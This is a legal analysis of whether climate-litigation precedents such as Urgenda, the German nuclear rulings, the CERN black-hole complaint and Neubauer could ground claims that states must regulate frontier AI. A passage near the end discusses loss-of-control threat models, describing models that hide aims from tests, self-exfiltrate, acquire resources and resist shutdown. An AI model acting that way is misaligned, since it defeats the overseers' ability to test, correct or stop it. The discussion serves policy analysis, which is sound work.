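Governments came closest to setting a risk threshold for frontier AI in Seoul in May 2024. According to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU signed a declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day. The ministers planned to work out thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. A court could have used an agreed threshold much like the 2°C limit. But the next summit, in Paris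 in February 2025, ended without an agreed threshold, and the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign its declaration.

Sixteen companies also made voluntary commitments in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds and can revise them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

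The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is much more detailed. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to assess the risks of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But the code is voluntary, Meta refused to sign it, and the developer decides, within the code's procedure, how much risk is acceptable. It also sets out what companies should do, while a claimant needs a standard for how much protection a state owes.

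The third text is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which governments adopted in 2024. The drafters deliberately put its principles at "a high level of generality", according to the explanatory report quoted by Druzin and colleagues. Article 16(4) requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI. A government can fulfil this duty by considering the question and deciding that no ban is needed.

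A claimant outside the EU has one promising argument. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Demir and Baykara*, common ground can come from the domestic law of most Council of Europe states. The EU's AI Act applies directly in 27 of the 46, and it obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A British claimant could argue that the right to life now requires such an obligation, even though the UK has left the EU. The government would answer that 27 states adopting one regulation together is weaker evidence of agreement than 27 separate decisions. British courts are also reluctant to go further than the European court. Even if the argument succeeded, it would establish only that the state needs some rules on risk assessment, not how much risk those rules may allow.

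### Falling short without an explanation

In *Urgenda*, the court also criticised the state for being unable to justify its policy. Paragraph 6.5 bases this separate ground on a duty of due diligence and good governance. In some circumstances, a state must properly substantiate that its policy stays above the lower limit of its fair share, so it has much less to explain where no such limit exists.

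The Dutch state's case suffered most because it had once aimed for a 30 percent emissions cut and then dropped the target. The UK offers the closest parallel on AI. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July announced that the government would seek to legislate. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill, so a claimant could fairly ask what changed.

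The parallel is imperfect because the Dutch state had in effect stated the minimum itself, when its environment minister told parliament that smaller emissions cuts would not be a credible path to 2°C. Labour promised a law without saying how much protection people needed, and governments are generally free to drop a bill.

A government could also offer a stronger defence than the Dutch state did. The Dutch state argued that the 25 percent cut was too great a burden, but cited only the short time left and the competition Dutch businesses face (paragraph 7.5.3). A government defending its AI policy could point to medical uses and argue that strict rules would also lead to deaths. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that UNESCO has encouraged states to use AI to protect the right to life. But they argue, following the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that regulators facing a possible catastrophe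 of unknown probability should leave a large margin of safety. On this view, a government should look for the cheapest effective protection instead of weighing uncertain disasters against certain benefits.

### Whether precaution can replace the standard

On Druzin and colleagues' view, a claimant would not need an agreed benchmark, because the precautionary principle already obliges states to regulate AI. They cite treaties on the climate, the sea and biodiversity, along with EU rulings that extended the principle to public health, and conclude that it now covers any grave but uncertain danger. They then connect it to the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a global treaty on civil and political rights, interprets that right as covering "reasonably foreseeable threats" even if nobody dies. They base the content of the duty on European case law, including the Russian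 mudslide case, which requires states to regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities.

Whether the precautionary principle extends beyond the environment is contested. In the 1998 beef hormones case, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body remarked that the principle, outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation". The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution in a passage about environmental damage and climate change.

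They also rely on *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Committee considered the danger that rising seas would pose to islanders in ten to fifteen years. This shows that a threat need not be imminent for the Committee to examine it. But although the islanders won on other rights, they lost on the right to life, partly because the Committee thought those years gave Australia time to protect them. A government could make the same argument about an AI catastrophe that it expects, if at all, in the 2030s.

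The biggest weakness is that scientists dispute whether AI poses a risk of extinction, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. At the Istanbul tip, only the timing was uncertain. Druzin and colleagues hope judges will extend the duty to disputed risks, arguing that a narrow reading would make the right to life useless against them. That is a reasonable argument about what the law should be, but the European cases they cite concern dangers that engineers already understood. In *Balmer-Schafroth* (1997), a case about a Swiss nuclear power station, the European court denied the neighbours a right to a court hearing because they had not shown a serious, specific and imminent danger to themselves.

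The argument also includes little detail on what states must do. Druzin and colleagues expressly leave the form of regulation to later work. A list of measures from licensing to supervision does not specify which models need a licence or what a developer must prove to get one, and a government with any AI law could claim to have covered part of the list.

The precautionary principle had a smaller role in *Urgenda*. The Supreme Court used it where the parties already agreed on the danger, for example to reject climate scenarios that relied on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide with technology that did not yet exist on that scale (paragraph 7.2.5). A claimant could use it in the same way against a government that admits the danger of advanced AI but relies on safety techniques that have not been invented.

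### Two draft claims

Setting aside for now any limits that EU law places on Dutch legislation, suppose the Dutch foundation drafts two claims. In the first, it asks the court to order the state to "ensure adequate regulation of frontier AI" by 1 January 2029. In the second, it asks for an order requiring the state to publish, within twelve months of the judgment, an assessment of the risks that frontier AI poses to life in the Netherlands. The state would have to set out its evidence, the measures it considered and its reasons for adopting or rejecting each.

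| Premise | "Adequate regulation" | Published, reasoned risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The state knows of a grave danger | Doubtful: the judges must find the danger serious enough to require new rules, against the state's experts | Probably holds: the state has acknowledged a possible catastrophe, and the dispute among experts is a reason to assess it |
| The danger threatens residents | Probably holds for cyberattacks and biological weapons | Probably holds, for the same reason |
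| Each state must do its part | Weak: Dutch rules may do little about foreign models | Holds: the state can do this alone, and other states' conduct is no excuse |
| An accepted standard fixes the minimum | Fails: nobody has agreed what is adequate | Partly holds: judges need only decide whether the state has given proper reasons |
| The state falls short without explanation | Fails: there is nothing to measure the shortfall against | Holds if no such assessment exists, but the state can publish a thin one |

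The wording of the order is another problem for the first claim. If "adequate" stays vague, nobody can tell whether the state has complied. But if the foundation makes it precise, say by demanding a licence for every model above a certain size, it is asking for legislation with specific content, which Dutch judges may not order. The foundation could instead ask only for a declaration that the lack of legislation is unlawful, which paragraph 8.2.6 of *Urgenda* allows, but it would still have to show what the law requires.

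The second claim has some support in European case law. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), about a gold mine that used cyanide, the European court found a violation of Article 8 because the authorities had not properly assessed the risks or informed the public. The applicants won even though they could not prove that the mine had caused their illness. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the court required states to make important information about their climate policy available to the public. But the applicants in *Tătar* lived near a particular mine, and a Dutch judge asked to extend the duty to a technology that companies mostly develop abroad might reasonably refuse.

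The state could also defeat the claim by publishing a few pages on AI, perhaps in a national risk assessment it already planned. A judge could check whether those pages address the main evidence, including the 2026 break-ins, but would probably not review them much further.

Even so, a proper assessment could help a later claimant more than it helps this one. Urgenda won largely because a minister had put in writing what the state considered necessary, and no government has yet done that for frontier AI. Officials who know about *Urgenda* would presumably word their assessment to avoid giving claimants a similar statement.

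## What must the German state do about dangerous technologies?

A German claimant worried about frontier AI could start from cases on dangerous technology, mostly nuclear reactors, instead of a climate case. Since the 1970s, the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) has decided what the state owes people who live with such technology. Article 2(2) of the Basic Law gives everyone the right to life and physical integrity, and the court derived from it a duty to protect (*Schutzpflicht*), the German constitutional form of a positive obligation. The court has described this duty in sweeping terms but has very rarely found a breach.

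### From abortion to nuclear reactors

The duty first appeared in a judgment on abortion. In 1974 the West German parliament legalised abortion in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy, and members of the opposition asked the court to review the law. In February 1975 the judges struck it down. They held that the state must protect unborn life from other people as well as refrain from taking it, and must use the criminal law if nothing else protects it sufficiently. Two judges dissented, partly because they thought the ruling turned a right designed to restrain the state into a reason for the state to punish.

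Two years later the court showed how much choice the duty leaves the government. The Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, had kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the president of the employers' federation, and demanded the release of its imprisoned members. Schleyer's son asked the court to order their release. In October 1977, days before the kidnappers murdered Schleyer, the judges agreed that the state had to protect his life but refused to tell it how, partly because terrorists could exploit a predictable response.

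In a lecture printed in *Technische Risiken und Recht* (Benda, Joschek and colleagues, 1981), the court's president, Ernst Benda, traced the duty from these two cases to the nuclear rulings of 1978 and 1979. Abortion and kidnapping threaten a life directly, but a reactor will most likely never kill anyone, so in the nuclear cases the court had to decide how improbable an accident must be before the state may accept the risk.

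### What the court decided in Kalkar

In December 1972 the authorities granted a first permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, a small town on the lower Rhine. This type of reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, in the form of plutonium. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. The Atomic Energy Act required "every necessary precaution" in the light of existing science and technology, and an appeals court thought that this general wording was not enough for something as dangerous as plutonium. It asked the Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) whether parliament should have written more concrete rules. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Constitutional Court upheld the Act, but later claimants take some of their best quotations from the judgment.

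Parliament must decide essential questions itself, above all those that affect fundamental rights. Whether to permit nuclear energy at all was such a question because of its far-reaching effects on people's freedom, equality and living conditions. Parliament had answered it by passing the Act, which also covered breeder reactors, and could leave the assessment of particular reactors to the authorities.

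Someone suing over frontier AI could argue that permitting it is an equally essential question. But the rule mainly restrains officials who act without a statute, and an AI developer, unlike a reactor operator, needs no permit from them. In 1989 the Higher Administrative Court in Kassel stretched the rule further when it blocked a plant in which the chemical company Hoechst wanted to make insulin with genetically modified bacteria. It reasoned that such plants were unlawful until parliament expressly allowed them, and parliament passed a genetic engineering act the following year. An AI claimant would want a similar ruling, but many legal scholars rejected this one because people may normally do whatever no law forbids, and it has remained an outlier.

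Protection must also keep pace with science. The judges compared three ways of writing a safety law. If it refers to generally recognised technical rules, officials can follow what most engineers already do, but the law lags behind new developments. A law that refers to the state of the art lags less. The Atomic Energy Act went furthest by referring to existing scientific knowledge as well. Under it, the authority must refuse a permit if science shows that a precaution is necessary but engineers cannot yet build it. The judges said this open wording gives fundamental rights "dynamic protection", because a fixed safety figure would soon be out of date. They added that parliament may have to re-examine its policy when unforeseen developments undermine it.

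The state must take precautions as far as practical reason requires. The more serious the possible harm, the less probable it has to be before the state must act. The authority may license a reactor only if damage to life and health appears practically impossible on current scientific knowledge. Benda contrasted this with ordinary policing, where an officer who sees a wall leaning over a pavement knows from everyday experience that it may fall. Nobody has such experience with a melting reactor core, so engineers must extrapolate from what they know about its parts.

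Citizens must bear the risk beyond that point, which German lawyers call residual risk. The judges thought that demanding absolute certainty would ban almost every technology, because human knowledge is limited. Benda concluded that people have no right to a life free of risk but can demand that the state minimise the risk. A risk is residual if the remaining doubt lies outside what science can currently test or give reasons for. Low probability alone does not make a risk residual, and a risk can stop being residual when researchers learn more. Benda said that where the boundary lies is extremely controversial even in nuclear law.

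The court also held that when the future is uncertain, parliament and the government bear the political responsibility, and judges should not replace their assessment because they have no legal criteria for doing so. All state bodies must try to recognise possible dangers in time, and parliament must act again if the responsible political bodies judge that the dangers have become probable. This condition is a problem for a claimant, because the bodies she wants to sue are the first to decide whether their duty has begun.

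Politics rather than law eventually stopped the reactor at Kalkar. Construction finished in the mid-1980s, but the reactor never went into operation, and the federal government abandoned it in 1991.

### A right to proper procedure

In 1979, a woman who lived near the Mülheim-Kärlich reactor, outside Koblenz, also lost her complaint about how the authorities had licensed it. But the majority of the judges held that an authority can violate the right to life by ignoring procedural rules that the state made to protect people. Benda pointed out that not every mistake in a large licensing procedure is that serious. The court also held that the state shares responsibility for the dangers of a plant it has approved.

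Procedural arguments proved more effective than the duty to protect on its own. In 1988 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the plant's first permit because the authority had not properly examined the earthquake risk. The reactor, which had been in commercial operation for about a year, never restarted.

An AI claimant lacks similar grounds. No German authority licenses frontier models in a procedure that residents can join, so there are no procedural errors to challenge. The state also doesn't share responsibility for a model as it does for a reactor it has approved. Introducing licences would therefore give the government's critics more grounds to sue than doing nothing would.

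### When the state breaches the duty

Courts find a breach only if the state has taken no protective measures at all, or if its measures are manifestly unsuitable or wholly inadequate for the goal, or fall considerably short of it. A resident who sued over the state's limit on lead in drinking water would lose even if she had good studies showing that half the limit would be safer, because the existing limit plainly protects people to some extent. She would have a chance if there were no limit, or one so high that it protected nobody.

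Parliament can also breach its duty to protect people by failing to act. Residents near Düsseldorf airport complained that parliament had never adapted the noise rules to heavier air traffic. In 1981 the court ruled against them, but it accepted that parliament may have to improve outdated protective laws and that, in an extreme case, people may directly challenge its failure to do so.

The court seemed to become stricter in its second abortion judgment, in 1993, when it relied on a rule against insufficient protection (*Untermaßverbot*). This is the counterpart of the better-known rule that the state may not restrict freedom excessively. Protection must be appropriate and effective, and parliament must base it on careful fact-finding and a defensible assessment. Applied to AI, the two rules would require parliament to protect the people whom developers endanger without excessively restricting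 the developers' freedom to work and do research. In later cases, however, the judges have often gone back to asking whether the measures were manifestly inadequate. They found no breach of the duty to protect in *Neubauer* either, and the complainants won on another ground.

The same restraint protects a parliament that wants to be stricter. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany decided to phase out nuclear power sooner, and the energy companies sued. Bundesverfassungsgericht (2016) found the accelerated exit largely compatible with the Basic Law. Parliament could, within limits, end the use of nuclear energy that it had earlier chosen to permit.

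### The woman who feared a black hole

The court has faced one claim that a technology would destroy the Earth. A German citizen living in Zurich feared that the Large Hadron Collider, then a new particle accelerator at the European physics laboratory CERN near Geneva, would create tiny black holes that would consume the planet in less than five years. She wanted Germany, as a member of CERN, to push for limiting the collisions to energies that older accelerators had already reached, at least until someone had refuted the danger empirically.

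Physicists had several independent answers. The collider might not produce black holes at all, and any it did produce should evaporate at once. Even if they were stable, cosmic rays had always caused such collisions in the Earth's atmosphere without doing harm. Dense stars such as white dwarfs could not exist if such black holes could destroy them. A safety group at CERN had confirmed an earlier finding that the collisions posed no danger, and a committee of independent scientists endorsed its report.

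In February 2010 a chamber of three judges refused to take up the complaint. Yet its decision, Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), contains strong statements on technological catastrophe that a claimant could quote. The judges wrote in paragraph 12 that it must be practically impossible for a scientific project to cause an "apocalyptic" event. Under paragraph 13, the state must take suitable precautions against catastrophic harm if there is an intelligible possibility of it that scientists discuss or that experts cannot completely exclude. If the state itself helps create the risk, it must stop doing so.

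The woman lost because she had not shown that there was a danger in the first place. The judges set minimum standards for a theory of catastrophe:

- The claimant has to give a coherent account of how the harm would come about. She can't simply demand that the state refute her warning, because officials could then no longer tell relevant warnings from prophecies.
- She has to engage with the attempts to refute her theory, at a professional level. Her supporting arguments may not contradict the established knowledge of the field.
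- Others must be able to check the causal steps independently. If a claimant could invent them for the occasion, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a disaster to fit it.

Her complaint fell short on each point. Some of her supporting ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", were unpublished, and nobody had worked them out even in outline. She also cited scientists who shared her concern, but as far as the judges could see, they claimed only that nobody had yet disproved their models. Most physicists thought that even the premises of those models were impossible. According to the English version reported in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the judges found that she had offered no "coherent account" of how the disaster would happen.

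The size of the feared harm did not help her. A greater harm lowers the probability that a claimant must show, but she must first show some intelligible connection between the experiment and the harm (paragraph 26). Otherwise, a claimant could win with any story that ended in the destruction of the Earth, however far-fetched. The judges contrasted her case with the nuclear cases, in which everyone agreed that radioactivity could kill and argued only about whether engineers could contain it.

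They also examined what the government had done. The government must use the available sources of knowledge, have experts analyse the risk and consider every defensible scientific view, but it need not follow each one. Once it has done this responsibly, a court may not decide the scientific controversy itself. The German government had met these requirements.

This is a sensible way to deal with a theory that nearly all physicists reject. It would work less well if experts were seriously divided, because a government could then choose the side that suited it and a court would hardly ever object. The decision also makes things hard for a lay claimant, who can't meet the professional standard without scientists willing to help her.

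### Triage and Ramstein

A claim about the duty to protect did succeed during the pandemic. People with disabilities feared that doctors would pass them over if intensive care beds ran out. No statute governed this choice, known as triage. Doctors had only their professional associations' recommendations, which allowed them to consider frailty and other illnesses when judging a patient's chances. In December 2021 the court held that parliament had violated the Basic Law's ban on disadvantaging people because of disability and had to act without delay, though it could choose how.

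The complainants did not have to prove that any hospital had turned a disabled patient away, which is encouraging for people who want to sue before a disaster. But they had advantages an AI claimant would lack. Parliament had done nothing specific to protect them, the constitution expressly protected their group, and medical experts could describe exactly how the harm would happen. Their success was also short-lived, because doctors challenged the triage law Parliament passed in 2022, and in 2025 the court declared it void on the ground that the federal parliament had no power to make it.

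The Ramstein judgment of July 2025 is relevant because the danger came from another state. Yemeni men whose relatives had died in an American drone strike in 2012 wanted Germany to do more to make the United States respect international law. Signals for such drones passed through the American air base at Ramstein in south-west Germany. The court held that Germany's duty to protect can extend to people abroad if the case has a sufficient connection to German state authority and there is a serious risk that the other state is systematically violating international law that protects life. The complaint failed because the judges saw no such risk, and they gave the government considerable room in assessing what its ally was doing.

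With frontier AI the geography is reversed, because most developers are abroad and the victims would include people in Germany. Those people clearly have a right to protection, but to protect them the German government would have to influence foreign companies or the governments of those companies' home countries, and judges give it the most freedom in foreign policy. In the CERN case, the Bundesverfassungsgericht left open whether the duty to protect also covers dangers from an international organisation to which Germany belongs.

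### Which AI risks are residual today?

AI-assisted cyberattacks no longer belong among the residual risks. OpenAI's agents broke into computer systems in July 2026, so the capability is not just theoretical. A claimant would still have to connect hacking with danger to life and health, but that is not difficult. In 2020 a ransomware attack crippled the university hospital in Düsseldorf, and ambulances had to take emergency patients elsewhere.

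Help with biological weapons probably no longer belongs to the class either. Experts can separately test whether a model's instructions are correct, whether people can follow them in a laboratory and whether they can get the materials. Governments and developers, including Anthropic, discuss the risk openly. The CERN decision requires only an intelligible possibility that experts take seriously, and this risk seems to meet that standard.

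Human extinction through an AI system that escapes control is much harder to classify. The claimant would be in a better position than the woman in Zurich, because no large majority of AI researchers considers the premises impossible, and the *International AI Safety Report* treats loss of control as a serious subject. But much of the argument concerns systems that don't exist yet. One common version also has a flaw that the judges criticised in 2010. It predicts that a dangerous model will behave well in every test until nobody can stop it, so a good test result can't count against the theory. Researchers can partly get around this by training a model to hide an aim and then checking whether their tests reveal it.

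A German court would probably treat human extinction as a residual risk today or dismiss the complaint as unsubstantiated, and the claimant would lose either way. Evidence about the individual steps that could lead to extinction might change that. The claimant could describe a causal chain that others can check if several independent teams showed, under realistic conditions, that models copy themselves to outside servers, obtain money and computing power, and keep running when people try to shut them down. She would still need experts to explain why the usual countermeasures would fail. The British government's test of GPT-6 Astra is the right kind of evidence because a state body carried it out, but it covers only an early step in the chain. A statement by the German government that it could not practically exclude a catastrophe would help her most, since judges defer to the government's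 assessment.

If a claimant got that far, the 2010 wording would require an apocalyptic outcome to be practically impossible, which nobody can currently demonstrate for the most advanced AI. Reactor engineers could at least estimate the probability of an accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Read literally, the standard might oblige the state to stop the development of some models. Judges would foresee this, which gives them a reason to be strict about what counts as a substantiated warning. They could also point out that a chamber wrote the 2010 wording in a case that did not depend on it, and that Kalkar's strict licensing standard came from the Atomic Energy Act rather than directly from the constitution.

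For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the claimant's main problem is the standard of review. Criminal law and the EU's AI Act already cover part of the danger, so she could not argue that the state has done nothing. She would have to show that the existing protection is wholly inadequate, which is hard to do when nobody has died.

She would do better to rely on the duty to investigate. In the CERN decision, the judges required state bodies to make every effort to recognise possible dangers as early as possible (paragraph 13) and to carry out a risk analysis with an expert assessment (paragraph 14). This gives a German claimant firmer support than the Dutch foundation had when it requested a published risk assessment. She could ask which expert analysis of frontier AI, if any, the government wants the court to defer to, and whether that analysis takes account of the research on loss of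 control.

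## How did the German court protect future freedom in Neubauer?

The complainants in *Neubauer* argued mainly that Germany had breached its duty to protect them from climate change, and they lost on that point. They won because emitting too much before 2030 would force the state to restrict people's lives severely afterwards, and the judges held that this prospect already affected the complainants' freedom.

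### A climate plan that stopped in 2030

The Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019 required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. An annex set yearly limits for six sectors, but only through 2030. The limit for transport, for example, fell from 150 million tonnes in 2020 to 95 million in 2030. In 2025, the government was to set the limits for later years by ordinance, a regulation that ministers issue under a statute. Parliament had to consent, but it was deemed to have done so if it had not considered the ordinance after six sitting weeks.

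The Act expressly gave nobody a right to sue over its emission limits, but it made a constitutional case much easier. Some farming families had already sued in Berlin to make the government meet its climate target for 2020. According to *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, the court dismissed their suit because the state could still do enough to protect them later. Once parliament had put emission limits in a statute, claimants had a law to challenge, and only the Constitutional Court can declare a law unconstitutional.

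The court decided four complaints together. Eleven individuals and two environmental associations filed the first in 2018, before the Climate Change Act existed. Fifteen people from Bangladesh and Nepal filed another, and ten German children and teenagers a third. The fourth came from nine people living on German islands or near the coast, including Luisa Neubauer of the youth movement Fridays for Future. The Hamburg lawyer Roda Verheyen represented these nine young people, and the environmental group Germanwatch and its partners celebrated their success in *Historic win for climate constitutional complaint* (2021).

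In its unanimous *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the two associations' complaints as inadmissible because the Basic Law does not let anyone complain as an "advocate of nature", but it admitted the individuals' complaints. A complainant must be affected in her own rights, but she need not be affected more than other people (paragraph 110). The legal scholar Mathias Hong defends this rule in Verfassungsblog's *Intertemporal Freedom in the Historic Climate Protection Ruling* (2023) with the example of a bomb that kills everyone in a town. He thinks it would be cynical to conclude that the bomb violated nobody's right to life.

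### Why the duty to protect was not enough

The judges accepted that the state must protect life and health against climate change, whoever causes it, and must also work for international solutions. Under their usual lenient standard, they found no breach, because the Climate Change Act aimed at climate neutrality and did not rely on adaptation alone. A policy without the aim of neutrality would be manifestly unsuitable, since warming continues as long as emissions exceed what nature and technology can absorb. Only building dykes and cooling cities while emissions continued would be wholly inadequate.

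The complainants replied that only a limit of 1.5°C would protect them, while the Act aimed for "well below" 2°C and preferably 1.5°C. The judges noted that the IPCC had compared the effects of 1.5°C and 2°C but had not claimed that warming must stop at 1.5°C, a judgment that depends on how much risk people will accept. Parliament could also reduce the danger to health in other ways, for example with flood defences and corridors that bring fresh air into cities. Two studies predicted that existing measures would cut emissions by only 51 or 52 percent by 2030, but the government still had time to make up the difference.

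The complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal lost too. The court left open whether Germany owed them protection. It reasoned that any such duty would differ from Germany's duty to people living in Germany, because Germany could not strengthen houses or build dykes in Bangladesh or Nepal. It added that Germany had in any case joined the Paris Agreement and passed laws to carry it out.

### From a temperature to a carbon budget

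The successful argument starts with Article 20a of the Basic Law, which obliges the state to protect "the natural foundations of life", partly out of responsibility for future generations. Nobody can file a constitutional complaint based on Article 20a alone, because it sets an objective for the state and does not give individuals a right. But the judges held that it still binds parliament. Elections encourage politicians to think short term, and people not yet born cannot vote, so the article would be pointless if each parliament could decide freely what it meant.

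The court read Article 20a as a duty to take climate action and eventually reach climate neutrality. Other interests can outweigh the duty, but it gains weight as climate change worsens. Germany also could not excuse itself on the ground that it produces only about 2 percent of the world's emissions. The Dutch judges had answered this objection partly by saying that every avoided tonne helps. The German judges added that Germany depends on other countries to cut their emissions, so it must maintain their trust and not give them a reason to stop.

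Article 20a contains no temperature limit, so the judges took one from the first section of the Act, where parliament had named the Paris target as the basis of the law. They held that parliament had thereby specified what Article 20a requires, and that the court could review the rest of the Act against that goal. Parliament may change the goal, but it must do so openly in new legislation, and it must justify any weakening (paragraphs 212 and 213). In *Urgenda*, the judges instead relied on figures that states had repeatedly endorsed at international conferences.

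As in *Urgenda*, the temperature limit implied a carbon budget. The IPCC estimated that from 2018 the world could emit another 420 billion tonnes of CO2 for a two-in-three chance of staying within 1.5°C, or 1,170 billion tonnes for 2°C. The German Advisory Council on the Environment, a group of expert government advisers, chose a limit of 1.75°C with the same chance. It calculated a national budget of 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020, based on Germany's 1.1 percent share of the world's population.

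The judges then compared this budget with the Act's yearly limits. Those limits covered all greenhouse gases, and CO2 makes up about 88 percent of German emissions. The table follows their calculation and adds a last row that applies the same percentage to the limits for 2030.

| Amount | Gigatonnes |
|---|---|
| Germany's CO2 budget from 2020 | 6.7 |
| Greenhouse gases the Act allowed from 2020 to 2030 | about 7 |
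| CO2 within that amount | about 6.2 |
| CO2 budget left after 2030 | about 0.5 |
| CO2 the Act allowed in 2030 alone | about 0.5 |

The court stated the remainder more cautiously, as less than 1 gigatonne, and noted in paragraph 246 that it "would barely last for a further year". The real remainder would be even smaller, because the Act's limits left out forestry, land use, and international flights and shipping. If emissions fell in a straight line from their 2030 level to zero in 2050, the target year at the time, Germany would emit almost 5 gigatonnes over those 20 years. To stay within the budget, it would have to reach zero little more than two years after 2030.

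### How a permission became a restriction

Although the Act's emission limits did not forbid the complainants to do anything, the judges found that allowing companies and households to emit would lead to restrictions on freedom later.

Almost everything people do causes some emissions, including heating a flat, driving to work and buying clothes. Each tonne that Germany allows now permanently uses up part of the budget. As the budget shrinks, Article 20a weighs more heavily against activities that cause emissions, and the duty to protect life and health reinforces it. The constitution will then require the state to restrict these activities, and the courts will accept restrictions that they would reject today. The present law helps determine how harsh those restrictions must be.

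The court held that a law already has a legal effect on freedom if it makes later restrictions unavoidable, and called this an advance interference-like effect (*eingriffsähnliche Vorwirkung*). How severe those restrictions are depends on how much time people have to prepare. A ban on petrol cars in 2031 would have little effect on a nurse who works night shifts if she could buy a cheap electric car or take a tram. If the ban came before either was available, she might have to give up her job.

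This step changed the standard of review, so the complainants no longer had to show that the state's measures were plainly inadequate. When the state interferes with freedom, it must justify the interference, which has to be proportionate, meaning that it may not burden people excessively for the sake of its goal. Because the judges treated the Act's limits as similar to an interference, they could ask whether parliament had spread the burden fairly over time.

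The court relied on a principle it called the intertemporal guarantee of freedom, under which present law may not push disproportionate restrictions of freedom into the future. One generation may not use up most of the carbon budget while making only mild cuts if the next must then make drastic cuts and lose much of its freedom. The court could not tell whether the restrictions after 2030 would be unreasonable, because the size of the budget was uncertain, but the risk was serious enough that parliament had to reduce it now.

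The judges found that the best way to reduce the risk was to plan early. A car maker that knows early how little transport may emit in 2035 can change its factories, and a young person can choose a career or a place to live with that in mind. The Act did not require enough early planning. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the government had to set limits for the years after 2030 only once, in 2025, and even that might be too late. The Act did not specify when further plans had to follow or how many years they had to cover. Parliament also had to decide the essential matters itself, either by setting the emission amounts or by giving the government detailed criteria for doing so.

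The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to correct the law and left the 55 percent target in force. The complainants therefore won only a right to a better plan, but parliament went further and tightened the target within months.

### Whose freedom the court protected

The successful complainants relied on their own freedom, which they expected to lose in their own lifetimes. Article 20a refers to future generations, and reports often describe the case as a victory for them, but the judges said that people who are not yet born have no fundamental rights they could assert (paragraph 109). The state's duty to protect life can extend to future generations, but no individual can enforce it for them (paragraph 146). The complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal could not use this argument about freedom because German restrictions after 2030 would not apply to them.

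Gallarati, in *The Future Rights of Present Generations*, thinks this approach spares courts from having to grant rights to people who don't exist or guess what they will want. Claimants of any age can sue if they show that a present law reduces their own later freedom. He also answers the objection that some harms, such as those from nuclear waste, may appear long after everyone now living has died. Generations overlap, so older people must leave younger ones enough room to fulfil their own duties to those who come next. This answer works when each generation would notice the burden it inherits, but it is less convincing for a danger that stays hidden for two hundred years, because no living person could point to a restriction of her own freedom.

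### Did the judges invent a right?

Hardly anyone in Germany had expected the outcome, according to *Climate Protection Order of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany*. The article cites the law professors Bernhard Wegener and Gerhard Wagner as critics of courts that push for climate action. In 2019, Wegener had published an essay on *Urgenda* whose title mocked the idea of saving the world by court order.

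In a Verfassungsblog article, Hong argues that the intertemporal guarantee and the duty to protect shield people from different things. The duty to protect concerns floods and heatwaves, while the intertemporal guarantee concerns the restrictions that the state will impose to prevent them. Hong is answering the suspicion that the judges wanted the complainants to win and invented a new right because the duty to protect did not produce that result. He accepts that the right was new, but thinks a new reading of a constitution can still be correct if the reasons for it are good. That is fair, although it does not settle whether the reasons were good in this case.

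A more serious problem is that the court seems to have used the same budget in two ways. It held that the figure of 6.7 gigatonnes was too uncertain to prove a breach of Article 20a. The IPCC's margins were large, including 400 gigatonnes in either direction for how strongly the climate responds to emissions, and the Act would nearly exhaust Germany's budget without exceeding it. Yet the judges relied on the same budget to find that the Act endangered freedom. In paragraph 247, they explained that the true budget might be larger or smaller, so the risk of an abrupt stop was real even though nobody could calculate it exactly. This reasoning is sound, but it requires at least a rough estimate of whatever is running out.

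The argument also depends on the later restrictions being legally unavoidable. The court reasoned that Article 20a would forbid a future parliament from missing the climate target, as governments often do, and leaving activities such as driving unrestricted. To weaken the target, parliament would have to decide openly and have good reasons. Without this constitutional duty, the complainants could only have predicted that politicians would one day restrict their freedom, and that prediction would not have given the Act any present legal effect.

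Others object to the kind of freedom that the court protected. Gallarati calls it, paradoxically, a "right to pollute", because the complainants won on their freedom to do things that cause emissions, while their claims about heat and flooding failed. One complainant also claimed a right to live in a climate-friendly way, but the judges rejected this because he had not explained it sufficiently. The best defence of the ruling is that people care about travelling and keeping warm, not about the emissions themselves. The court required parliament to create the conditions in which they could do these things without CO2. Still, the ruling enforces an environmental duty through the freedoms that the duty will restrict, so it protects people from floods only indirectly.

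### The complaints against the federal states

In January 2022 a chamber of the court refused to take up eleven further complaints, mostly from minors and young adults. The complainants argued that weak or missing climate laws in Germany's federal states, the Länder, endangered their future freedom in the same way. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding the regulation of greenhouse gas reduction pathways* (2022) explains that an advance interference-like effect exists only if the legislature is bound by a "roughly recognisable emissions budget", and neither the Basic Law nor federal law assigned one to any particular state.

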